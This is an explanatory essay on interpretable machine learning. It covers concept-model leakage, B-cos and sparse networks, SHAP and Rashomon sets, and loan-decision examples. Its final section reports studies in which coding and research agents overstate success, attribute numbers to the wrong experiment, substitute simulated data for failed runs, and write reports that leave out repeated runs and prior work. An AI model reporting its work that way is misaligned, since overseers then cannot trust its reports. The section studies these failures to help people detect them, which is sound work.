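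*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) reports signs of both problems on CUB, the standard test for these models. CUB contains 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Researchers usually give every photograph of a species the same concept labels, decided by majority vote, so a bird can be labeled as having black legs even when a branch hides them. These shared labels agree with the annotators' labels for individual photographs only about 82% of the time. Yet concept models match the shared labels about 95% of the time, which suggests that they infer concepts from the species.

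The audit also measured how well the concepts predict a bird's species. Classifiers given the annotators' own labels for each photograph identified at most 37.5% of the birds. A standard concept model trained on those labels identified 58%, and a variant that stores extra numbers for each concept identified 68%. Some of the extra accuracy probably comes from information that the concept names don't express. The 37.5% isn't a strict limit, though, because only one person labelled each photograph and yes-or-no labels omit differences of degree that a network can detect.

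To find out where it enters, Saralajew and colleagues limited how much of the image each concept score could depend on, then predicted the species from the scores alone.

| Area available to each concept score | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the image | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| A patch of 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| A patch of 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32.0% |
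| A patch of 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 15.9% |

The networks may also differ in other ways, but the size of the drop suggests that much of the species information comes from outside the relevant part of the bird. Training the 33-pixel model to predict species as well as concepts raised its species accuracy to 55% and lowered its concept accuracy to 71%. Even with small patches, a score could depend on the wrong part. With the shared labels, scores for concepts about the body, wings and tail mostly depended on the head, which is the best clue to the species. Labels for individual photographs reduced this bias.

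Leakage also makes corrections unreliable. If the score for "curved beak" reflects the species, the second step will use a person's correction as evidence about the species. In the variant with extra numbers, blurring the relevant part of a bird changed the predicted species in 19% of cases but lowered the concept's score by only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a person reading the scores would have seen almost no reason for the change.

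Defenders of concept models reply that some leakage is useful. A list of 112 concepts can't describe everything that distinguishes 200 species, so a model limited to the list would be less accurate. Saralajew and colleagues accept this, but want researchers to identify the extra information before crediting the concepts for the model's accuracy. That seems right, because leakage can mislead a user who needs to know the reason for a prediction, even if it is tolerable to one who only needs the prediction to be good.

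Other researchers try to reduce leakage during training. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) adds penalties designed to do this, and reports better species accuracy on CUB and at least comparable concept accuracy. But the audit shows that both measures can be high when leakage is severe, so neither can show that the penalties worked. Tests that blur part of the image are more informative.

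### Comparing parts of an image with learned examples

Prototype networks don't need named concepts. They describe each region of an image by a list of numbers and compare it with prototypes, which are learned examples usually tied to patches of training photographs. The score for class $k$ is

$$s_k = \sum_j w_{kj} \, \max_r \, \text{sim}(z_r, p_j)$$

Here $z_r$ describes region $r$, $p_j$ is a prototype, "sim" measures their similarity, and $w_{kj}$ is the prototype's weight for the class. If a bird's best matches to two prototypes are 0.9 and 0.4, and their weights are 2 and 1, the score is 2.2. The network can explain the score by showing the user each matching region beside its prototype. Rudin and her colleagues published the best-known version in 2019 and reported accuracy comparable to that of the same network without prototypes.

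The pictures can mislead, though. Two patches may match because of their colour, texture or background, and the pictures don't show which. Saralajew and colleagues also note that the features in a deep layer need not line up with the image. A region's numbers can depend on pixels far outside the patch that the user sees, so a highlighted beak may match because of the wings. Some designers add training penalties that encourage features to stay in place but can't guarantee it, and others cut the image into parts before comparing them.

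*COMIX* (2025) combines prototypes with a type of network that can trace its features back to the pixels exactly.

### Networks that reduce to one linear map per image

Many ordinary image networks are piecewise linear. For a given image $x$, the output equals $W(x)x + b(x)$, where the matrix $W(x)$ and the remainder $b(x)$ depend on which units are active. In principle, $W(x)$ gives the contribution of every pixel, but it usually looks like noise, and $b(x)$ is not attributed to any pixel.

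B-cos networks remove the remainder and replace the usual weighted sum in each unit with

$$\text{B-cos}(x; w) = |\cos(x, w)|^{B-1} \, \hat{w}^{T} x$$

where $\hat{w}$ is the weight vector scaled to length 1 and $\cos(x, w)$ measures how closely the input's pattern matches it. With $B = 1$ this is an ordinary weighted sum. With $B = 2$ and inputs of length 1, a match of 0.9 gives 0.81 and a match of 0.3 gives 0.09, so the better match counts nine times as much instead of three. Training therefore favours weights that resemble the patterns they detect. The whole network still reduces to a single matrix for each image, and the score for "cat" is an exact sum of pixel contributions that a person can view as a picture.

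In *B-cosification*, Arya, Rao and colleagues (2024) converted ordinary pretrained networks to this design and trained them further. The table gives the accuracy of some of the converted networks on ImageNet, a large standard set of photographs.

| Network | Ordinary | B-cos from scratch | Converted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, older training recipe | 76.1% | 75.9% | 76.5% |
| ResNet-50, newer training recipe | 80.9% | 75.9% | 77.3% |
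| DenseNet-121 | 74.4% | 73.6% | 76.3% |
| ViT-B (a vision transformer) | 75.3% | 74.4% | 75.3% |

Of the twelve converted networks, five became more accurate, one stayed the same and six became less accurate. The extra training may account for some of the gains. Only the ResNet-50 with the newer recipe lost more than one point. Its 3.6-point loss matters more for current systems, because it suggests that a B-cos network may not keep all the benefit of a modern training recipe. Longer training does help B-cos networks, since a larger one reached 80.2% in *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* (2023). On average, converted networks matched B-cos networks trained from scratch in about a fifth of the training time.

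Arya and colleagues tested the explanations on grids of nine photographs from different classes. They measured what share of a class's positive contribution fell on the photograph of that class. For ResNet-18, a small network, the share rose from 21% to 88% after conversion.

This kind of explanation is exact but covers only one image. A logistic regression uses the same weights for every applicant, whereas a B-cos network produces a new matrix for every photograph. The explanation is therefore more useful to a customer asking about one decision than to an auditor asking about all of them. The picture also shows which pixels mattered, but not whether their shape or colour did. *FaCT* (2025) addresses this by adding sparse autoencoders and calculating exactly how much each of their features contributes to the output, though somebody still has to work out what each feature means. *B-cos LM*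 (2025) converts language models in a similar way, so that users can see how much each word contributed to the result of a particular task.

### Transformers with few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to make the inner workings of a language model readable. They trained small transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was not zero, so each unit had few connections for a person to trace.

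They measured readability with 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a piece of text with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, a program removed as much of the model as it could while keeping the error below a fixed level. The remaining parts form a circuit, and a circuit with fewer connections should be easier to understand. Circuits in a sparse model were about one-sixteenth the size of those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well.

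The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One unit responds to any opening mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. When the text ends, an attention head uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's value, which determines whether the closing mark is single or double.

Another circuit counts nested brackets by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. Two open brackets among 10 words or symbols give an average of 0.2, but two among 40 give 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 given by one among 10. Gao and colleagues therefore expected the model to make mistakes on long lists, and it did, as did ordinary models of similar ability. This prediction is better evidence of understanding than the size of a circuit.

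When the total number of weights stayed fixed, setting more of them to zero made circuits smaller and easier to read but predictions less accurate. Making the model larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved both readability and accuracy. However, sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they don't expect the method to produce a readable version of the most capable models. They chose the small circuits because they looked simple, yet each still took about a day's work.

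Sparse models may be more useful for studying ordinary models than for replacing them. In early tests, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with links to an ordinary model. Changing the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark then changed the ordinary model's output as expected. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that people can interpret many of a sparse model's nonzero weights individually, which is not true of ordinary models.

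### A language model with a concept layer

Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion weights from the company Guide Labs, applies the idea of a concept bottleneck to general text. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe how it splits the transformer's final internal state into three parts before predicting each word:

$$\bar{h} = \hat{k} + \hat{u} + \varepsilon$$

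Here $\hat{k}$ is a sum of named concepts from a library of more than 33,000, $\hat{u}$ is a sum of unnamed concepts that the model learned, and $\varepsilon$ is the remainder. Because the last layer is linear, the score of every possible next word is exactly the sum of contributions from the three parts. At most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts contribute to each prediction.

The table compares its average benchmark scores with those of other open models of similar size, before and after training to follow instructions.

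| Model | Before instruction training | After instruction training |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

The other models used 2 to 16 times as much computing power in training, so the table doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the concept layer. All of them are also well behind the best models of late 2026. For a fairer comparison, Madsen and colleagues trained smaller models of many sizes with and without the layer. They conclude that the layer reduces performance by a small amount that stays the same as models grow. But the large concept library handicapped the smallest models, which makes the trend look better than it is.

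The concept layer supplied 87.6% of the total strength of Steerling's predictions before instruction training, but this figure includes the unnamed concepts. For example, if the named concepts contribute 2 units to a word's score, the unnamed ones 5 and the remainder 1, the concept layer supplies 87.5% of the score, though a reader can name the source of only 25%. Madsen and colleagues could have raised the layer's share to 100% by dropping the remainder. They kept it because removing it made the model noticeably less capable.

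Leakage is possible here too. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept called "sports" that also carries information about gender. The concept's reported contribution to a word would be exactly right, but its name would leave out gender. To limit leakage, they often replaced the model's predicted concepts with the correct labels early in training. They also penalised overlap between named and unnamed concepts, but their measure of that overlap rose from 1.55 to 2.86 during instruction training. The transformer that produces the concepts is as opaque as any other, and Madsen and colleagues don't claim that people can understand the whole model.

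### What an automated search would choose

It is unclear whether any AutoML product offers these designs as ready-made options. The model families H2O searches don't include them. XNAS rewarded networks for separating classes internally, but it chose only among ordinary layers.

Some of the designs would be easy to add to an automated search. A B-cos layer can replace the corresponding layer in many existing networks, so a search could treat $B$ as one more hyperparameter. A search could also treat the number of nonzero weights as a second goal and return a Pareto front, although the computation required would limit it to small models. For concept models, *AnyBottle* already automates the choice of concepts. Tapli and colleagues also offer a way to score a list of concepts before training, based on whether each image matches a few concepts strongly or many weakly. On ImageNet100, relevant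 concepts scored better than Roman law terms and random strings.

A search that minimised only prediction error would tend to choose leaky concept models, whose concept scores carry information that the concept names leave out. In the bird audit, letting each concept score depend on the whole image raised species accuracy but also caused leakage, and so did training the scores to predict species. The designer would need to build a check into the search, such as rejecting any model that stays accurate when random strings replace its concepts.

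## What a fitted model can and cannot say about its own predictions

The customer whose loan application failed wants the reasons for one prediction. The bank can explain it in three ways, listed from most to least exact. With an additive model, it can report the terms that the model added up. With a self-explaining network, it can report the weights that the network produced for this applicant and used in the prediction. For any other black box, it needs a separate program, such as SHAP, to work out an explanation from outside the model.

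### The terms of an additive model

The table shows how an additive model might score one application, with invented numbers. Positive numbers push the prediction towards default.

| Term | Applicant's value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | | −0.85 |
| Checking account | Overdrawn | +0.60 |
| Length of loan | 36 months | +0.50 |
| Amount | 6,000 euros | +0.20 |
| Age | 45 | −0.15 |
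| Amount and length together | 6,000 euros over 36 months | +0.10 |
| Score | | 0.40 |

The score converts to a probability of $1/(1+e^{-0.40})$, or about 60%. A bank that refuses anyone above 50% would refuse this applicant, mainly because of the overdrawn account and the length of the loan.

*Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) calls the explainable boosting machine's explanations of single predictions exact. An analyst can also use them to work out what would have changed the decision. Suppose that at 12 months the curve for length gives −0.30 and the pair term is 0. A 12-month loan would then lower the score by 0.90, to −0.50, and the predicted risk to 38%.

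*Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions* (2026) explains that the software shifts every curve so that it averages zero. Otherwise it could add 1 to the curve for age and subtract 1 from the curve for amount without changing any prediction. The +0.50 for length therefore compares this loan with the average, rather than with the shortest loan on offer. The terms add up to a score, not a probability, so a term's effect on the risk depends on the other terms. Here the 0.50 raises the risk from 48% to 60%, but for an applicant whose other terms sum to −3 it would raise it only from 5% to 8%.

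An exact description of a model can still describe borrowers poorly. Logistic regression provides a standard error for each weight, but Fang, Tan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines* that estimating the uncertainty in the boosting machine's curves has required bootstrapping, which means refitting the model many times on resampled data. Bootstrapping takes a lot of computation, and a user who skips it sees the +0.50 without knowing whether another sample of loans would have given +0.10. Fang and colleagues change the boosting so that it averages its trees instead of summing them, which lets them calculate the uncertainty directly.

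An expert may also find no justification for a curve. *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026) proposes training the most accurate additive model first and then letting an expert remove or add terms, with some loss of accuracy. If a search has constructed input features for the model, the exact terms refer to those features, which may mean nothing to a loan officer.

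### Weights produced for one applicant

Logistic regression uses the same weights for everyone. Kadra, Pineda Arango and Grabocka (2024), in *Interpretable Mesomorphic Neural Networks For Tabular Data*, built a network that produces new weights for each case. Its score has the form

$$f(x) = w(x) \cdot x + b(x)$$

where $x$ is the list of the applicant's inputs, $w(x)$ is a list with one weight per input, and $b(x)$ is a constant for that applicant. A deep network reads $x$ and outputs the weights and the constant. A linear step then multiplies each input by its weight and adds up the results, so input $j$ contributes $w_j(x)\,x_j$. Training adjusts the deep network until the final predictions fit the data, with a penalty on large weights. B-cos networks reduce to a similar form for each image.

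Kadra and colleagues tested the design on 35 classification datasets with between 690 and 539,383 rows, giving every method up to 100 tuning trials or one day. Ranked by AUC, the design did significantly better than logistic regression, single decision trees and random forests. Its results did not differ significantly from those of CatBoost or of an ordinary network with nearly the same architecture. On the 18 two-class datasets, it also did better than neural additive models, which learn one curve per input with a small network. The results suggest that producing weights for each case does little to reduce a network's accuracy, although a test on 35 datasets could miss a small loss, and the comparison predates the best foundation models for tables.

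The weights are also quick to compute. On the German credit dataset, getting them to explain the network's predictions took 0.01 seconds, while explaining the ordinary network's predictions with SHAP took 17.7 seconds.

This account does not explain how the deep network produces the weights, and Kadra and colleagues themselves call that network non-interpretable. A loan officer can see that the amount had a weight of 0.5 for one applicant and 0.1 for the next, but not why the weight changed. As with B-cos networks, an auditor gets a different set of weights for every case and no general explanation of the model.

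The weights can even mislead the applicant they were computed for. Suppose $x$ is the requested amount, in standard deviations above the average, and the network gives it the weight $2 - x$. For an applicant with $x = 1.5$, the weight is 0.5 and the amount adds 0.75 to the score. The applicant might conclude that asking for less would lower the predicted risk. But at $x = 1.4$ the weight is 0.6 and the amount adds 0.84, so the predicted risk goes up. The reported weight was the one the model used, but it applied only to the original amount.

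Kadra and colleagues tested how well one case's weights classify its neighbours on an artificial dataset shaped like two half-moons. The weights correctly classified 84% of the ten nearest cases from each class, and 77% of the 200 nearest from each. They also measured faithfulness, which is how well the reported contributions match the effects of changing the inputs, with 1 as the best score. Their network scored 0.987 on artificial linear data but 0.621 on non-linear data, where a version of SHAP explaining the ordinary network scored 0.970. A likely reason for the drop is that the weights change from case to case. On another measure, infidelity, their network did slightly better than SHAP on the same non-linear data.

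There is also more than one exact way to divide a prediction among the inputs. If the true score is the product $x_1x_2$, an applicant with $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 3$ scores 6. Weights of (3, 0), (0, 2) and (1.5, 1) all give exactly 6, but the first pair attributes the whole score to $x_1$, the second attributes it all to $x_2$, and the third divides it equally. The penalty on large weights favours (0, 2), although the two inputs play the same role in the product. An additive model allows only one division once its curves are fixed, because each input always has the same curve.

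### Estimates from outside the model

KNIME's *eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a ready-made workflow last edited in January 2026, follows the more common approach in AutoML tools. It supplements any classifier that its AutoML component produces with SHAP values, partial dependence curves and a small decision tree that imitates the classifier.

SHAP uses the same averaging formula as Shapley values for hyperparameters, but the quantity it divides is the gap between one applicant's prediction and the average prediction. For any group $S$ of inputs, it needs the prediction the model would make if it knew only those inputs. A model can't leave inputs blank, so the program has to fill in the rest, and there are two main ways to do so:

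$$v_{\text{marg}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(x_S, X_{\bar{S}})\right], \qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(x_S, X_{\bar{S}}) \mid X_S = x_S\right]$$

Here $x_S$ contains the applicant's known values and $X_{\bar{S}}$ the remaining inputs. The marginal version draws the remaining inputs at random from all customers, while the conditional version draws them only from customers who share the applicant's known values. If the inputs are independent, the two versions give the same result.

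For an additive model without pair terms, marginal SHAP returns the same centred terms that can be read directly from the model. When inputs interact, SHAP divides the credit between them by a fixed rule. In the product example, each input gets 3 of the 6 points if the inputs are independent and average zero.

Correlated inputs cause more trouble. Suppose a dataset holds two measures of debt, $x_1$ and $x_2$, that are always equal, and an applicant is 2 units above average on both. The three models in this table all give the applicant a score 2 points above average, and they agree on every other real applicant too.

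| Model | Marginal SHAP for $x_1$, $x_2$ | Conditional SHAP for $x_1$, $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5x_1 + 0.5x_2$ | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| $x_1$ | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |
| $2x_1 - x_2$ | 4, −2 | 1, 1 |

The marginal version assigns credit according to each model's formula, so it correctly gives none to an input that the model ignores. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) describes this advantage. But the marginal version does this by running the model on customers whose two debts differ, and no such customers exist. A complex model's predictions for these customers can be almost anything, because no training data constrained them. In the last row, the two debts even get values with opposite signs. *shapr* (2025), which presents software for the conditional version, warns that marginal values lead to misleading conclusions when inputs depend strongly on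 each other.

The conditional version avoids impossible customers but credits $x_2$ even in the model that ignores it. A customer who had an error in $x_2$ corrected would get the same score as before. The conditional version can still help an auditor. If a bank removes sex from its model but keeps inputs that reveal it, a conditional value for sex can show that the predictions depend on information about sex.

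*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) emphasises that the two versions answer different questions. Users may not realise that their software uses one by default. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases of TreeSHAP, the widely used program for tree ensembles, default to the marginal version. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts gave the highest rating for clarity to a variant that may also be the least realistic. It treats every missing input as independent of all the others, which creates even more impossible cases.

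How the program filled in the missing values also affects Schmitt's SHAP values for the German table. The amount and length of a loan are correlated, so the share of a prediction attributed to each depends partly on that choice.

### Different explanations from equally good models

The accounts so far each describe a single model, but an automated search builds many, and those near the top of its leaderboard may explain the data differently. *Performance is not enough* (2023) demonstrates this with a linear model, a decision tree, a random forest and a neural network fitted to the same artificial data. All four explain 72.9% of the variation and have the same average error, but for two of the three inputs, their curves show different relationships to the outcome.

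Cavus, van Rijn and Biecek (2025), in *Beyond the Single-Best Model*, measured how well the best model from a search represents the others that are nearly as accurate. They ran H2O on 35 regression datasets for up to six minutes each, with a limit of 20 models, not counting ensembles. From each run they kept the Rashomon set, defined here as the models whose error was within 5% of the lowest. For each input, they drew a partial dependence curve for every model in the set, averaged the curves, and estimated an uncertainty band around the average by resampling the models. Their measure, coverage, is the share of points at which the best model's curve lies inside the band.

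On six datasets, no other model came within 5% of the winner. Coverage was below 70% on 15 of the remaining 29 datasets. It was lowest, at 14%, on data about forest fires, where 21 of 22 models performed nearly equally well. The winner's curve for temperature sloped slightly downwards there, while the average curve rose. Anyone who read only the winner's explanation would have concluded that hot weather hardly matters or even reduces the damage.

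Low coverage doesn't always mean such a contradiction, because the band describes the average curve and narrows as more models are added. With 16 models, it extends about half a standard deviation on either side of the average, so most individual curves lie outside it even if their shapes are similar. With two models, it stretches from one curve to the other, so coverage is close to 100% however much the curves differ. Cavus and colleagues report that coverage fell as the share of near-equal models rose, with a rank correlation of −0.53, and interpret this as greater diversity of explanations. The narrowing of the band probably accounts for some of that correlation.

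Their follow-up, *Quantifying Model Uncertainty with AutoML and Rashomon Partial Dependence Profiles* (2026), adds 29 two-class datasets, and coverage was below 70% on 28 of them. On the German credit dataset, 17 of 22 models counted as near-equal and coverage was 3.6%. But the band was about three percentage points wide on average, so the best model could lie outside it and still differ little from the rest. The margin was also generous, since models with an AUC of about 0.77 counted as near-equal when the best had 0.81.

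The follow-up also used artificial data with known true curves. In all 18 tests, the averaged curve was closer to the truth than the winner's, by anywhere from very little to about half. The head of credit could therefore learn more about borrowers from the average than from the winning model. The refused customer could not use the average, because it doesn't describe any single model and the bank used only one.

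Explanations of single predictions also differ between models. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, trained four kinds of tree ensemble and a logistic regression on 24 datasets, and compared how SHAP ranked the inputs only for cases that all five models classified the same way. In 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons, the rank correlation between two models was below 0.5. The correlation averaged 0.68 between tree ensembles and 0.42 between a tree ensemble and the logistic regression. In 76.8% of comparisons, the models' three most important inputs were not the same.

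One of the datasets records American adults' incomes. For people whom XGBoost and logistic regression classified the same way, XGBoost's main inputs were marital status, family relationship and occupation, while the regression's were education, sex and age. An auditor looking for sex discrimination would find a warning sign only in the regression's explanation. Yet the relationship column includes "husband" and "wife", which reveal a person's sex, so correlated inputs may again explain part of the disagreement.

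Thackshanaramana concludes that the type of model causes the disagreement, not random variation in training. The evidence for ruling out random variation is weak. Two XGBoost models trained with different random seeds gave identical rankings, but XGBoost's default settings involve hardly any randomness, so the two models were probably the same. The study also used different SHAP programs for trees and for the regression, which may have added to the gap between them. When it compared neural networks with one another, 34.4% of the pairs disagreed substantially.

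Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, tested random variation more thoroughly. They trained 100 networks at a time with the same design and data, changing only the starting weights, the order of the examples or which units were randomly switched off during training. They compared pairs of near-best networks on cases where both predicted the same class. On tabular data, networks with different starting weights generally shared the fewest important inputs. A bank that retrains a network on the same loans could therefore give a customer the same decision for different reasons.

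How much models disagree about which inputs matter depends heavily on the data. In *X-Hacking* (2024), Sharma, Mukherjee and colleagues ran an AutoML system on 23 datasets and looked at the models that were more accurate than a standard random forest. On about a third of the datasets, the forest's most important input was among the top three inputs in every one of these models. On another third, it fell outside the top three in nearly all the models.

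A bank can check its own explanations with little extra computation, because the search has already trained other models to compare. Thackshanaramana suggests averaging the rank correlations between the models' explanations of one prediction. When the average for four models was above 0.7, a fifth agreed with them 89% of the time, compared with 34% when the average was below 0.5. The bank could then tell customers which reasons depend on its choice of model. Agreement doesn't prove that the reasons are right, since several models can share the same mistake.

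Explanations of different models can disagree without any of them being false, because each can accurately describe its own model. Even exact explanations of two additive models can disagree.

### Questions that no account of a model can answer

None of these accounts can explain why the bank uses this model. A reason for choosing it has to compare it with the alternatives, and a fitted model contains only its own curves or weights. Madsen and colleagues make a related point about networks, that even a perfectly faithful explanation covers only one arbitrary member of the Rashomon set. The choice of model decides the outcome for some applicants. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) restates the argument that if one model refuses a loan and an equally accurate one would grant it, the applicant has grounds to question the decision. The bank can't answer that complaint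 with the list of terms in the model that refused the loan. It would need the record of the search and the reasons of the people who set it up.

The accounts also can't show whether an association is causal. A model learns which values occur together, and different causes can produce the same pattern. In the worked example, shortening the loan from 36 months to 12 lowers the predicted risk from 60% to 38%. Long loans may be associated with default because people who are short of money ask for more time. The 12-month loan would raise this applicant's payments from about 167 to 500 euros a month before interest, which could make default more likely. The model does predict a 38% risk for the 12-month loan, but that isn't evidence of how shortening the loan would affect this borrower.

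Importance scores have the same limit. *MinShap* (2026) describes a chain of three variables in which each affects the next and the last affects the outcome. For example, education might affect income, which affects savings, which affects default. Once a model includes savings, education adds nothing to the prediction. If every link adds the same amount of random variation, Shapley values still attribute 11% of the variation explained by the three inputs to education, 28% to income and 61% to savings. The 11% doesn't show whether education acts directly, acts only through the other variables or is merely correlated with them. The marginal version of SHAP does describe an intervention, but only on the model's inputs, so it doesn't show what would happen if the borrower's actual circumstances changed.

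Finally, a model can't show what its training data left out, because it would be the same whatever the missing records contained. A lender knows the outcomes only of loans it granted. Suppose its officers used to lend to applicants with overdrawn accounts only if they knew them personally, and 10% of those borrowers defaulted. The curve would show little risk in an overdraft, even if 40% of all applicants with overdrawn accounts would default. The model would have no term for the officers' knowledge of the borrowers because the data didn't record it.

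People also remove data on purpose, as Schmitt did to balance the two classes. If the bank in the worked example discarded repaid loans this way before fitting the additive model, the curves would stay roughly the same, but the starting value would rise from −0.85, which corresponds to a 30% risk, to about 0. The refused applicant's score would become 1.25, and the predicted risk would be 78% instead of 60%. The printed terms would still add up exactly to the score, so a reader could explain the difference only with a record of how the bank prepared its data.

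## Do agents that build models report truthfully what they did and why?

Older search programs leave a log of settings and scores that people have to interpret. A model-building agent also writes a report in plain words, and the head of credit can ask it why it chose a model and get an answer.

Suppose the bank's agent reports that it tested 40 configurations and that adding the monthly burden raised the AUC from 0.78 to 0.80, because the burden captures what borrowers can afford. It adds that it chose boosted trees because default risk depends on combinations of inputs. This report makes three kinds of claim, and the agent can be right about one and wrong about the others. The number of configurations and the two AUCs are about what the agent did, and anyone can compare them with the log. The remark about what borrowers can afford is about why the result works, and testing it takes a further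 experiment. The stated reason for choosing boosted trees is about the agent's own reasoning, and no file directly records what led the language model to that choice.

### Claims that go further than the work

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) studied real conversations between software developers and coding agents. They call a claim about the agent's own work unfaithful if the agent's records contradict it or do not support it. They sampled sessions at random and compared 435 work reports with the commands, edits and messages that came before each one. Of these, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 57 contained three or more.

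The rate per claim is lower than the rate per report, because one report can contain many claims. Yang and colleagues could determine whether each of 2,356 claims in 409 of the reports was faithful. Their published detection rates imply that about 484 of these claims, or one in five, were unfaithful.

The analysis of what kinds of error agents make used a separate set of 339 claims that a user had challenged and the agent had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. Some claims contain more than one kind of error, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

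| Kind of error | Share of the 339 claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | The agent edited one form and reported that all changes were in place, but other fields on the page still worked the old way |
| Misreported observation | 13.3% | The agent reported 14 open tasks when there were 10 |
| Faulty technical explanation | 12.4% | The agent presented one possible cause of silent audio as the established cause |
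| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | The agent reported that a new fix was running well, but the health check was for an older version |

The agents had often done real work. In one case, the agent merged the changes, passed 225 tests, sent the result to an online repository and reported "Done", but it had sent the result to the wrong place, so the developer's request was unfulfilled. A developer who checked only whether the tests had passed would have missed the error. An agent at the bank could make the same kind of mistake by testing a model on last year's loans and reporting that it works for all applicants.

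Dealing with a disputed claim took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time, though half the cases took less than six minutes.

This evidence concerns software in general and comes from developers who agreed to publish their logs, so the rates may be different for agents that build models. The disputed claims also overrepresent errors that users easily notice, such as a program that still crashes. A wrong explanation of why a good model works has no visible signs, so faulty explanations may be more common than 12.4% suggests.

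### Real numbers from the wrong experiment

Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, examined agents whose work is closer to model building. They reanalysed *Into the Unknown*, a benchmark in which nine agents each wrote follow-up studies to 15 recent papers in the computational and physical sciences. A language model judged whether each study honestly reported the work behind it, and 21 of the 135 studies passed.

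The test was strict because a submission had to meet every criterion that applied to it. Submissions failed 52% of the checks on whether the paper matched the code and 38% of those on whether its numbers came from recorded results. They almost never failed checks for outright cheating, such as writing a result directly into the code (1%). In typical failures, a paper reported 400 rounds of training when the logs showed 320, or ten random starts when the agent had run nine.

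The pass rate depends heavily on the agent and on the judge. The best agent, from OpenAI, passed on 11 of its 15 tasks, while six of the nine agents never passed. The official judge was also an OpenAI model, so its verdicts might have been biased towards OpenAI's agents. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had a model from Anthropic rejudge 30 of the submissions. It also found the fewest faults in the OpenAI agents' work, but it passed 12 of the 30, compared with the official judge's 6.

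People checked 256 numbers from 18 submissions by hand to find out where unsupported numbers came from. Of these, 211 were reported results rather than settings, and 53 of the results lacked support. In 47 of the 53 cases, the number existed in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run. Alfaqeeh and colleagues estimated this share at 81% after correcting for how they had chosen the sample. The other six numbers appeared in no result file. The agents may have invented them, but they may also have quoted them from earlier papers or calculated them without saving them.

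One agent reported a standard deviation as the error itself. Another credited its new method with the baseline's score. A third reported a multiplier of 1.57, but the only line with that number recorded a time of 1.57 seconds.

Such a mix-up could decide which model the bank uses. Suppose the log shows an AUC of 0.81 for a stacked ensemble and 0.77 for an additive model, but the agent reports 0.81 for the additive model. The bank would adopt the additive model, believing it loses no accuracy. An auditor who searched the log for 0.81 would find it and might conclude that the report was correct.

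Fabricated results can be a bigger problem than misattribution. *YouRA* (Woo, Lee and Huang, 2026) cites an earlier benchmark, MLR-Bench, in which coding agents produced fabricated or unverified results in roughly 80% of cases. Some of those agents had replaced the output of failed runs with simulated data. The 80% figure includes results that were unverified but not necessarily invented, so the two benchmarks' figures are not directly comparable. Still, a bank can't assume that every number in a report comes from a real run.

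### Accurate statements with something missing

A report can also mislead when all its numbers are correct. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI. Two agents, running on the models Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each had 3,000 GPU hours to invent a training method that would beat a strong existing one. When they made little progress, both repeated nearly identical training runs, which can make a useless method look better by chance.

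Readers can allow for this only if they know how many runs there were, as with an analyst's unreported trials. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the repeated runs only in passing and for some of the metrics, and Sol's did not mention them. Fable 5's method had not improved performance, although its write-up claimed that it had.

Both write-ups also explained in detail how their methods worked, although the methods did little. They barely acknowledged the earlier work behind those methods. A newer model, GPT-6 Astra, got the highest score with a method based partly on the human invention that the test used for comparison. It had searched the code for that invention's name but did not mention the invention in its write-up. Owen and Bye conclude that the write-ups weren't directly untrue but left out that the methods were unhelpful, already known, or both. Checking individual sentences against the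 log could miss such omissions because no sentence is false.

A smaller study found more honest reporting. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave agents the research questions of two unpublished papers and read all the resulting code and model output. They found no hidden or misrepresented experiments. The agents started with attractive claims and withdrew them when the results were negative. When the researchers repeated one of the tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol, it also reported a negative finding instead of inventing a positive one.

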